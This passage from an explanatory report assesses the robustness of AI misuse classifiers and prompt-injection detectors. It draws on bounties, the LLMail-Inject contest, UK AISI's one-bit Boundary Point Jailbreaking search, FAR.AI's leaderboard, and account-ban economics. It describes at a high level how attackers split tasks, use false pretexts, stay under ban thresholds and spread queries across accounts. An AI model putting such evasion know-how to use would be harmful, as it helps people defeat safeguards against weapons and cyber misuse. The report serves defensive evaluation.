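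The production system's test was too small to establish its rate very precisely. If participants had made five times as many queries and found five vulnerabilities, the rate would have been the same, but the interval would have narrowed to about 0.002 to 0.012 and barely overlapped with the first system's.

Discovery times are also hard to interpret. The one attack found on the production system took 30 hours by its finder's account, out of roughly 1,736 hours of testing by all participants. Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but this minimum comes from a single discovery, whereas a system with 13 discoveries has 13 chances of a quick one. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the production system's one.

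The later systems also did better against universal jailbreaks. Four attacks on the first system and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, but no attack on the cascade or the production system did. However, expert testers outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Changes between the rounds

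The protected model changed twice over the four rounds. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that the system's resistance to attack depended mostly on the classifiers. The models may still have differed in how well they followed heavily disguised requests.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It gave participants the old questions and their rubrics for practice, which probably helped them write better reports. The new questions could have been easier or harder, and the first bounty's results suggest that differences in difficulty between questions can be large.

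Anthropic also raised the maximum payment to $35,000, began rewarding more detailed answers, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants therefore had more reason to search for a universal jailbreak but less reason to report an attack that worked on only six questions, which would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The apparent fall in vulnerabilities could partly reflect what people chose to report.

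Early and later queries may not be comparable. Early participants used a limited allowance of API credits, while later ones had access that used no credits. Without that limit, people may make more careless attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries without making the system any safer.

The count excludes participants whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to remove people who were using the free access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but its effect depends on the system under test. If a classifier misses more attacks, an active attacker's refusal rate can fall to 5% or less, and the count then excludes that attacker's queries.

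### A contest with stacked prompt-injection detectors

Anthropic's bounties tested misuse classifiers. The best public contest on combined defences against prompt injection is Microsoft's *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Nasr and colleagues, its organisers told participants which defences they faced and included a setting in which all the defences ran together.

Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message while it summarised a user's mail or answered a question about it. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, escape detection and trigger a message with the right recipient and content. In the hardest version, the message also had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

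The contest used Spotlighting, the text-marking defence that Nasr and colleagues also tested, and three types of detector. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a text classifier, and the LLM judge is a language model asked to flag injections. TaskTracker applies a linear probe to the change in a model's activations after the model reads outside material.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the second from March to April. Across both, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew how each defence worked in general but not its exact settings. They never saw the assistant's reply, but after each submission they learned whether a detector had flagged it and which parts of the attack had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

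Abdelnabi and colleagues use the team success rate, which is the share of teams that eventually solve a challenge they attempt. The second column below gives this rate for the hardest task in the first phase, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column gives the share of submissions that each detector missed in a later replay of 25,323 first-phase submissions that had triggered the assistant's email tool.

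| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Replayed attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 39.6% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 23.9% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| All combined | 16.6% | 0.2% |

Combining the defences cut the team success rate to about half that of the best single defence. This is direct evidence that an ensemble can remain useful against people who know its components and can revise their attacks. But one team in six still succeeded, although the combined detectors missed only one replayed attack in 500. (The replay left out spotlighting and added a second version of TaskTracker.)

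The 0.2% and 16.6% figures differ mainly because they count different things. The replay included attacks written for every defence in the contest, many of which no longer worked against the LLM judge. Teams facing the combined defences could discard failed attempts, keep revising, and needed only one success. They could also practise against each defence separately in other challenges, much like an attacker who solves one stage at a time.

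If a team's success against one defence were independent of its success against the others, the four separate rates would multiply to about 4.4%. The actual combined rate was nearly four times as high. Skilled teams tend to do well against every defence, so their successes overlap. Stronger teams were probably also more likely to attempt the combined challenge.

The replayed attacks fit the theory of combined detectors better. Of these attacks, 11.0% evaded both Prompt Shield, a text classifier, and the first version of TaskTracker, an activation probe. That is close to the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent. By comparison, 7.3% evaded two versions of TaskTracker, when independent misses would have given 2.8%. The classifier and the probe therefore complemented each other better than the two similar probes did, as Anthropic also found with its own probe and classifiers.

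Teams that beat Prompt Shield made an average of 89 submissions first, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the LLM judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them.

Evading a detector also tended to weaken the attack. About 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged triggered the assistant's email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Fewer than 1% of all first-phase submissions achieved every objective, although many teams eventually succeeded.

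For the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated the detectors, strengthened the assistant's instructions and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. No submission then beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. On Phi-3, a weaker open model, the contest's leaderboard lists three solutions to one challenge with the same combined defences. The researchers made all their changes at once, so the effect of each change cannot be isolated. The second phase also had fewer participants and lasted only five weeks.

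The combined detectors were also too strict for normal use. They wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary business emails, while the individual detectors flagged between 0% and 5.7%. More teams would probably have gotten past a version loose enough to deploy.

There is no clear 2026 equivalent. Abdelnabi and colleagues identify two other large contests on attacks against AI agents, both with papers published in 2026. Neither added external defences, so the contests' results concern the models' own resistance to injection.

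### Bounties in 2026

OpenAI's bounties had different winning criteria from Anthropic's. In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 top reward but reduced the number of questions to five.

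In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme private and ongoing, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Its announcement, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), does not say whether anyone had won. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the GPT-5.5 terms covers all prompts, answers and findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes attacks by the company's own automated search and by outside experts, but gives no bounty results. The higher reward could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wants more people to look for them.

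According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of external bounty testing had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of progress, because the 2025 demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate a 1,000-hour test would find none about 76% of the time.

Soon after the launch, a security researcher claimed to have beaten Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). The company has since opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. It would score how much capability a jailbreak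 unlocks, how broadly it works, how easy it is to weaponise and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale could make future bounty results easier to compare, since companies currently choose their own questions and pass marks.

### Who takes part and what they report

Bounties are good at finding weaknesses that the developer did not think to test. In Anthropic's first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed this error. A large group of participants also tries more varied approaches than one team or one automated search.

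Failure to find a jailbreak is harder to interpret, partly because bounties end. If Anthropic had closed its public demonstration after five days, it would have reported that no one had succeeded on all eight questions. Real attackers can continue for months and use methods that other people publish.

Participants also volunteer, and developers select among those who apply. Anthropic considered applicants' experience and ethical judgement for its first bounty, which is prudent but excludes the people it most wants to stop. The money may not attract the best attackers either. Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours in the first bounty and $55,000 for 3,700 hours in the demonstration. That averages about $20 and $15 an hour, and most participants earned nothing.

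The rules influence which attacks people look for. Willison (2025), a software developer, criticised Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks because an attack that works on only some questions would still reveal "concerning gaps". Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable help with every step of a complicated process. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. That argument is weaker for an expert who needs help with one or two steps, or someone who can combine several partial jailbreaks.

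Some participants may keep their best attacks, because a working jailbreak can be worth more to them than the reward, and reporting it leads the developer to fix it. Others may report theirs to a different buyer. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* claims that 0DIN, which runs a separate bounty, already held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the public one appeared. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that claim, but a developer's own bounty might not have received those attacks.

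Developers can also withhold attacks, which gives them time to repair a weakness before others copy it but prevents outsiders from checking the result or testing the same attack on another system. Microsoft instead released LLMail-Inject's 208,095 distinct prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues later used a language model to write 500 new attacks from patterns in that collection. In tests without separate detectors, 90 of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2, without any revision.

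## Tests of commercial systems by outside expert teams

Bounties rely on volunteers, most of whom have limited time. Developers also let specialist teams, including UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI, attack their systems. A team can spend months building an automated attack, and the developer may exempt its accounts from bans. These tests come closer than bounties do to what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve, although some of their conditions would be hard to get without the developer's cooperation.

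### An automated search with one bit of feedback

In February 2026, UK AISI's red team published Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search for a single attack that works on many harmful questions. BPJ has decision-only access, so each query returns a single bit. Most earlier automated attacks needed more, such as the detector's confidence score or its weights. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports results against two commercial systems. The team scored each attack on questions about biological misuse that the search had not used.

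| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Date of the version attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of running the search | $330 | $210 |
| Average rubric score without BPJ | 0% | 0% |
| Average rubric score with BPJ | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

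The percentages are rubric scores, not success rates, and Davies and colleagues left empty answers out of the averages. The 25.5% is therefore the average completeness of the answers the system gave. This rules out one reading mentioned earlier, that a quarter of the answers were complete and the rest were empty.

The testers then improved how they questioned Claude, for example by asking again, and the average score rose to 68%. The best of several attempts per question averaged 80.4%. This suggests that much of the shortfall in the first result came from weak answers by the protected model rather than from the classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar effect in STACK.

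The two systems were tested with different questions and attack targets, so their scores can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic supplied the questions for the test of its own system, while the testers wrote a different set around OpenAI's policies. An attack on Anthropic's system had to get both the question and the answer past detection, so that result applies to a detection ensemble. The search against OpenAI's system targeted only the input classifier.

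Davies and colleagues also ran BPJ against a much weaker detector, a small general-purpose model with written instructions. BPJ needed about 25,000 to 30,000 queries to defeat it, less than a twentieth of what either commercial system took. Harder questions in the commercial tests may explain some of the difference, but the stronger classifiers probably also made the search longer. At about 2,000 queries per dollar, the extra queries cost only a few hundred dollars.

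Random variations failed even against the weak detector, so the number of attempts mattered only because the search could learn from them. One bit of feedback per query was enough for it to learn, whereas the automated search that McKenzie and colleagues ran against Claude Opus 4 had stalled without human help.

### What the search did not have to do

BPJ used no inside knowledge of either company's classifiers, but it triggered many flags, so UK AISI's exemption from bans was an important testing privilege.

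Only the part of the attack that defeated the classifiers was fully automatic. The protected model can still refuse a request that gets past the classifiers, and the testers handled those refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

The costs in the table exclude months of development. UK AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute has withheld some details and released no code. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets, and most such attackers would probably struggle to build BPJ from the published description. A leaked working version would remove most of that difficulty, because the search is cheap to run.

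UK AISI probably attacked an older design than Anthropic's latest. Davies and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 as it stood on 27 November 2025. Four days later, Cunningham and colleagues began a month-long shadow deployment of the probe-based production system on the same model. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally processes real traffic without making the live decisions, so an earlier generation was probably still making them.

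Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the attack at least six weeks before publication. They reproduced it and developed defences specific to it, so the scores describe the systems as they were in November 2025. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop this type of search and recommends batch-level monitoring. Highly random verdicts might also hinder the attack, but Davies and colleagues assumed that a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text and did not test BPJ on systems with such randomness.

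### Hours of expert work

UK AISI has also measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably draw out forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

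The increase holds for those two systems but does not establish a trend across one company's models. UK AISI reports one attack on each system and does not name the systems, which may come from different developers. The expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. A public weakness that hasn't been fixed can cut the time to minutes, even if the rest of the system is strong.

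By then, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely even among recent releases, from basic jailbreaks that anyone could find to ones that took specialists many hours. Jailbreaks for subjects other than biology were often much easier to find on the same model, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

More capable models were not clearly harder to attack. In data from a public contest on AI agents, UK AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to the effort developers put into their defences. Greater capability can help an attacker, for instance when the protected model can process a language or encoding that a weaker detector cannot.

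OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls OpenAI's "strongest set of safeguards to date". UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

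OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-5.6, it ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It describes its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the model's system card nevertheless reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of UK AISI's testing before launch, some of them developed within hours. Penligent writes that the jailbreaks kept working during long agentic tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

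| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The later tests covered a different subject, so these times do not show that progress stopped in 2026. Network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so a developer can't block cyber requests as broadly as requests about biological weapons. UK AISI suggests that, for this reason, subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend.

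Expert hours also understate the total effort, because they presumably leave out the time the testers had spent on earlier systems, learning which approaches tend to work and building their tools. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far more than seven hours to match the attack on the second biology system.

### Testing and repair

These tests are part of a longer collaboration between the institutes and the developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of work with most of the leading companies, including tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. His team found attacks, reported them and helped the companies fix them. UK AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

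The cooperation affects what the results mean. The developer normally repairs the weaknesses that testers report, so a published jailbreak may no longer work by the time anyone reads about it. But testers who return after each repair know which attacks the developer has already seen and may guess what it changed, while an outsider would have to discover this by trial and error.

Test conditions also differ. In the BPJ work, Anthropic provided the test questions and the testers had exempt accounts, but the search received only the classifier's decisions. A test in which the testers could also read a detector's scores or design documents would measure something different, even if it took the same number of hours.

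### A leaderboard of known techniques

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same attacks on several companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them for general use. They used software to combine the techniques into complete attacks, and tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer.

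FAR.AI used a very large but fixed set of attacks. The software sent each one as a single message through the developer's ordinary programming interface, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and did not change the attacks in response to the replies.

The tests covered five domains of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, before they tried it on all 72.

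| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The differences between models are too large to be due to chance. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it had tested two weeks earlier. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

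An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, so strong classifiers on one product do little to prevent harm if a similarly capable product has weak ones.

The tests do not show whether detection ensembles produced the two clean results, because FAR.AI tested complete products and did not measure how much each layer contributed. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent more than a year improving layered defences. But the companies also train their models differently, and the leaderboard does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the detectors.

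Progress within one company can also be uneven. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

### How the judge affects the count

An automatic judge classified each attack as a success or a failure. It combined three graders, which measured how fully an answer complied with the request, how relevant it was and how many expected harmful details it contained. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's results with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes.

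A judge that misses so many successes makes the 75% bar much harder to reach. The formula for judge errors given in the first section can be rearranged to find the true success rate a at which an attack would be expected to score 75%:

a = (0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%

If the errors were the same for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on almost every request to count as universal. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low for this reason.

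The problem is most serious in biology, where the judge missed 33% of real successes. At that rate, even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and would usually fall below the passing threshold. The miss rate must have been lower for some attacks, since ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 passed. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence of security in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11.4% of real successes.

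On the other hand, the results may overstate the attackers' success. The judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, but nobody systematically checked whether they were correct, so some successful jailbreaks may have produced detailed instructions that would fail in practice.

### What zero successes can rule out

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts on Claude Fable 5. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws would be

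(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test is therefore good evidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the 67 techniques can form more than 100 million distinct attacks. If the sample was representative of them, a share of 0.3% would still amount to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound also covers only combinations of these techniques. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that search for a weakness by querying the target repeatedly, naming BPJ as an example. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Running BPJ against Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 cost $330. That figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard estimate of more than $14,000 for a random search, because the models were different,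 but the estimate is not a minimum for a better search.

GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak in any domain. The difference in method may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the two tests, the requests were different, and UK AISI's jailbreak also worked on agentic tasks that FAR.AI did not include. If Penligent's account is right, GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern, with UK AISI finding jailbreaks in every round of its testing and none appearing on the leaderboard.

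FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks also leaves out attacks that succeed on a smaller share of requests. Franco's short automated searches, described earlier, got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of requests and from Fable 5 on 5.0%. FAR.AI's count would not include an attack with either success rate.

FAR.AI uses the tests to define what it calls the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer should deploy reasonable, current defences so that no known or easily discovered attack of these types reliably produces dangerous help. Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because other companies already block the same techniques. Passing mainly shows that an attacker who recombines public methods without adapting them is unlikely to find a reliable jailbreak quickly, and FAR.AI does not claim that it makes a model secure. This protection is still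 useful, because recombining public methods takes much less skill than building BPJ.

### Why experts got further than bounty participants

Experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's cascade of exchange classifiers, although bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote, without identifying them or saying how long they took. The researchers thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system, so the experts may have come from one of these organisations. The footnote does not apply to the later production system with a probe.

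Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the reason for the gap has to be inferred. The number of queries is unlikely to explain it alone, because BPJ used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, only slightly more than the bounty participants sent to the cascade. But BPJ put all its queries into one search, in which each answer could guide later attempts, while the bounty queries were split among many people who were competing for a reward and had little reason to share what they learned. Good tools can therefore get much more information from the same number of queries.

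Total working time is probably not the main difference either. Three people working full-time for three months would put in about 1,500 hours, while bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system. But a team can spend those hours developing one method and reuse it on the next system. A participant who has to earn a reward within a few weeks has less reason to develop a reusable method.

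BPJ succeeded without inside knowledge. Anthropic's bounty participants may even have started with more information, because they received a description of the first system's architecture and, in later rounds, practice questions. It is unclear whether the experts who broke the cascade had additional information. An exemption from bans is also unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Anthropic had invited the bounty participants to attack its classifiers.

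FAR.AI's results give a rough estimate of how much skill matters. Both sets of attacks drew on the same 67 techniques, but an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations in one set and a random process chose them in the other. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. At those rates, finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini would take about 56 attempts on average with random combinations and about two with this red-teamer's choices.

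Random and expert-guided attacks mostly succeeded in the same places. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds. For a poorly defended model, a low-effort random test can therefore show a developer where an expert would succeed.

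On the best-defended models, the same expertise in choosing among known techniques did not raise the count above zero within 500 attempts. The expert successes against Anthropic's classifiers involved automated tools, and BPJ succeeded by using the results of hundreds of thousands of queries to revise its attack step by step. Against strong ensembles, the experts' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from their ability to build and run an adaptive search, which takes much less skill to repeat than to develop.

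## What changes in actual use: account bans, traffic monitoring and recorded bypasses

Most attack tests leave out the measures that a developer can apply to a customer over days or weeks, such as closing accounts that trigger too many flags, checking customers' identities, limiting requests per account, comparing traffic across accounts and patching weaknesses as they are found. Testers often have a good reason to switch off bans. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results become more erratic.

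Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer might combine these measures. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then closes the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. The developer also buys jailbreaks through a bounty and retrains its detectors on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

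### What bans add to the cost of a search

UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers used 660,000 queries from accounts that Anthropic had exempted from bans. The number of ordinary accounts that such a search would need is

accounts = queries × share flagged / flags allowed per account

If the classifiers flag half the queries and the developer closes an account after 100 flags, the search produces 330,000 flags and needs about 3,300 accounts. The table varies these assumed values.

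| Share of queries flagged | Flags before closure | Queries per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 3,300 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 330 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 660 |

The queries cost about $330. If each new account cost $1 to set up, 3,300 accounts would cost $3,300, ten times as much as the queries. If identity checks raised the price to $20 per account, they would cost $66,000, which would deter many amateurs but probably not a government.

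Rate limits make an attack slower rather than more expensive. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, an attacker with ten accounts would need 66 days to send 660,000 queries, even if the developer never closed an account. During that time, the developer could notice the attack or change the classifier.

A developer cannot make the ban rule too strict, because harmless users trigger flags too. Anthropic's production classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic in the trial described earlier. At that rate, a company sending 1,000 ordinary requests a day would collect 100 flags in about 200 days. The rule therefore has to count flags within a limited period or as a share of an account's traffic. Even then, a toxicologist will trigger far more flags than the average customer.

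Stricter classifiers make it harder to decide which accounts to ban. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more attacks, but it also makes each flag weaker evidence that the user is an attacker, so a fair rule has to tolerate more flags before banning an account.

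### Looking across accounts

An attacker who knows or guesses the ban threshold can stay below it. In the example, an attacker who abandons each account after 50 flags needs 6,600 accounts, but none of them is banned.

Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Thousands of new accounts sending slight variations of the same text would stand out, even if each account sent only a few. Davies and colleagues recommend combining several sources of data, with some analysis in real time and some afterwards. They borrow this approach from conventional cybersecurity, where defenders accept that some attacks will get through and design the wider system to withstand them.

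The main evidence for batch-level monitoring is the large number of flags produced by Davies and colleagues' search. They write that a monitor may be able to detect such patterns, which is a reasonable inference but not a measured detection rate. An attacker could also adapt to the monitor, for example by sending queries more slowly or mixing them with ordinary ones.

Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards it uses alongside Fable 5's classifiers. Offline monitoring can take more time and compute than a classifier that has to decide before the user gets an answer, but the user may already have the answer by the time the monitor finds a problem.

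### How attackers avoid the extra cost

Bans and monitoring raise the cost of finding a jailbreak much more than the cost of using one, because a finished jailbreak gets past the classifiers and so causes few flags. If one group paid for 3,300 accounts to find a jailbreak and shared it with 1,000 people, that would average about three accounts per person.

Attackers can also practise on a substitute system, where the target's developer cannot see them. The transfer attack in STACK worked on a third of the questions, with only 40 rewordings of each sent to the target. Even if the target flagged every rewording, an account with a limit of 100 flags could try two questions before being closed.

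Slow enforcement can remove most of the protection that account bans provide. An automated client making two queries a second can send 172,800 in a day and 660,000 in just under four days. If the developer reviewed flagged accounts once a day instead of closing them automatically, the attacker would need about four accounts instead of 3,300. With a weekly review, one account could be enough.

Patching can also be slow. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own repair timetables and don't guarantee action. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has direct experience and a stake in the issue. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

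### How recorded misusers got past safeguards

The developers' threat reports describe people who used much simpler methods than automated search. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT while developing malware. The models refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the users asked for pieces of code that were not malicious on their own.

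In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* that attackers had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. By November 2025, the group had recorded a case in which a user it linked to China was refused, then got useful help by presenting the same kind of request as part of a hacking competition.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most serious case from that year. A group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, and gave it small tasks that seemed innocent without their context. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and closed the accounts as it identified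 them over the next ten days.

Even an accurate detector can miss a task divided this way if it judges one exchange at a time, because each exchange may be harmless on its own and the evidence of misuse is in the sequence. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually revealed the campaign, which supports the argument for monitoring across requests. However, some of the break-ins had already succeeded by the time the campaign was detected.

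These cases mostly involve cyberattacks and malware, areas where developers allowed many ambiguous requests at the time. They are poor evidence about the stricter classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. They also provide more information about what users asked for than about which detectors, if any, the users had to evade.

The best-known prompt injection attack on a deployed product is EchoLeak, developed by researchers at the security company Aim Security and disclosed in June 2025. It exploited a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An outsider could send one email that later caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and then past separate controls on links and outside content. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said no customers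 had been affected.

EchoLeak shows that several different defences can fail together in a commercial product. It gives no attack success rate because the researchers were demonstrating that a route existed. An attacker with the same route could have sent the email to many companies, so even a low success rate per email might have been enough.

### Lessons from malware and phishing detectors

Two older types of detector show how differently determined researchers and ordinary criminals can behave. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to recognise malicious files. They took the product apart and found that its model was strongly biased towards rating files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. They used this to create one general-purpose disguise for malicious files. It worked on all ten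 programs they took from a list of the most common malware of May 2019, and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

The researchers had a copy of the product on their own computers, so they could study it for as long as they liked without Cylance noticing, and an account ban would not have stopped them. A chatbot's classifiers normally stay on the developer's servers, which makes this kind of inspection much harder. The Cylance case is closer to what could happen if a company used an openly available detector, or if someone stole a private one. Cylance announced a fix within days, but had to distribute it to customers' computers as well as its own servers.

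*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, which used images of web pages to recognise imitations of well-known brands. The evasions mostly involved simple visual changes, such as blurred, altered or missing logos. The pages gave little sign that the criminals had calculated how to deceive the detector's model, the approach attackers commonly take in academic papers.

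The title's claim is easy to overstate. A phisher has no reason to use optimisation if a blurred logo works, but might try harder if blurring stopped working. The images also don't show how many pages the criminals tried first. Still, the study suggests that a developer who tests only against sophisticated optimisation may miss the attacks customers are most likely to face. The pretexts in the 2025 threat reports fit the same pattern.

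### Why field records give no success rate

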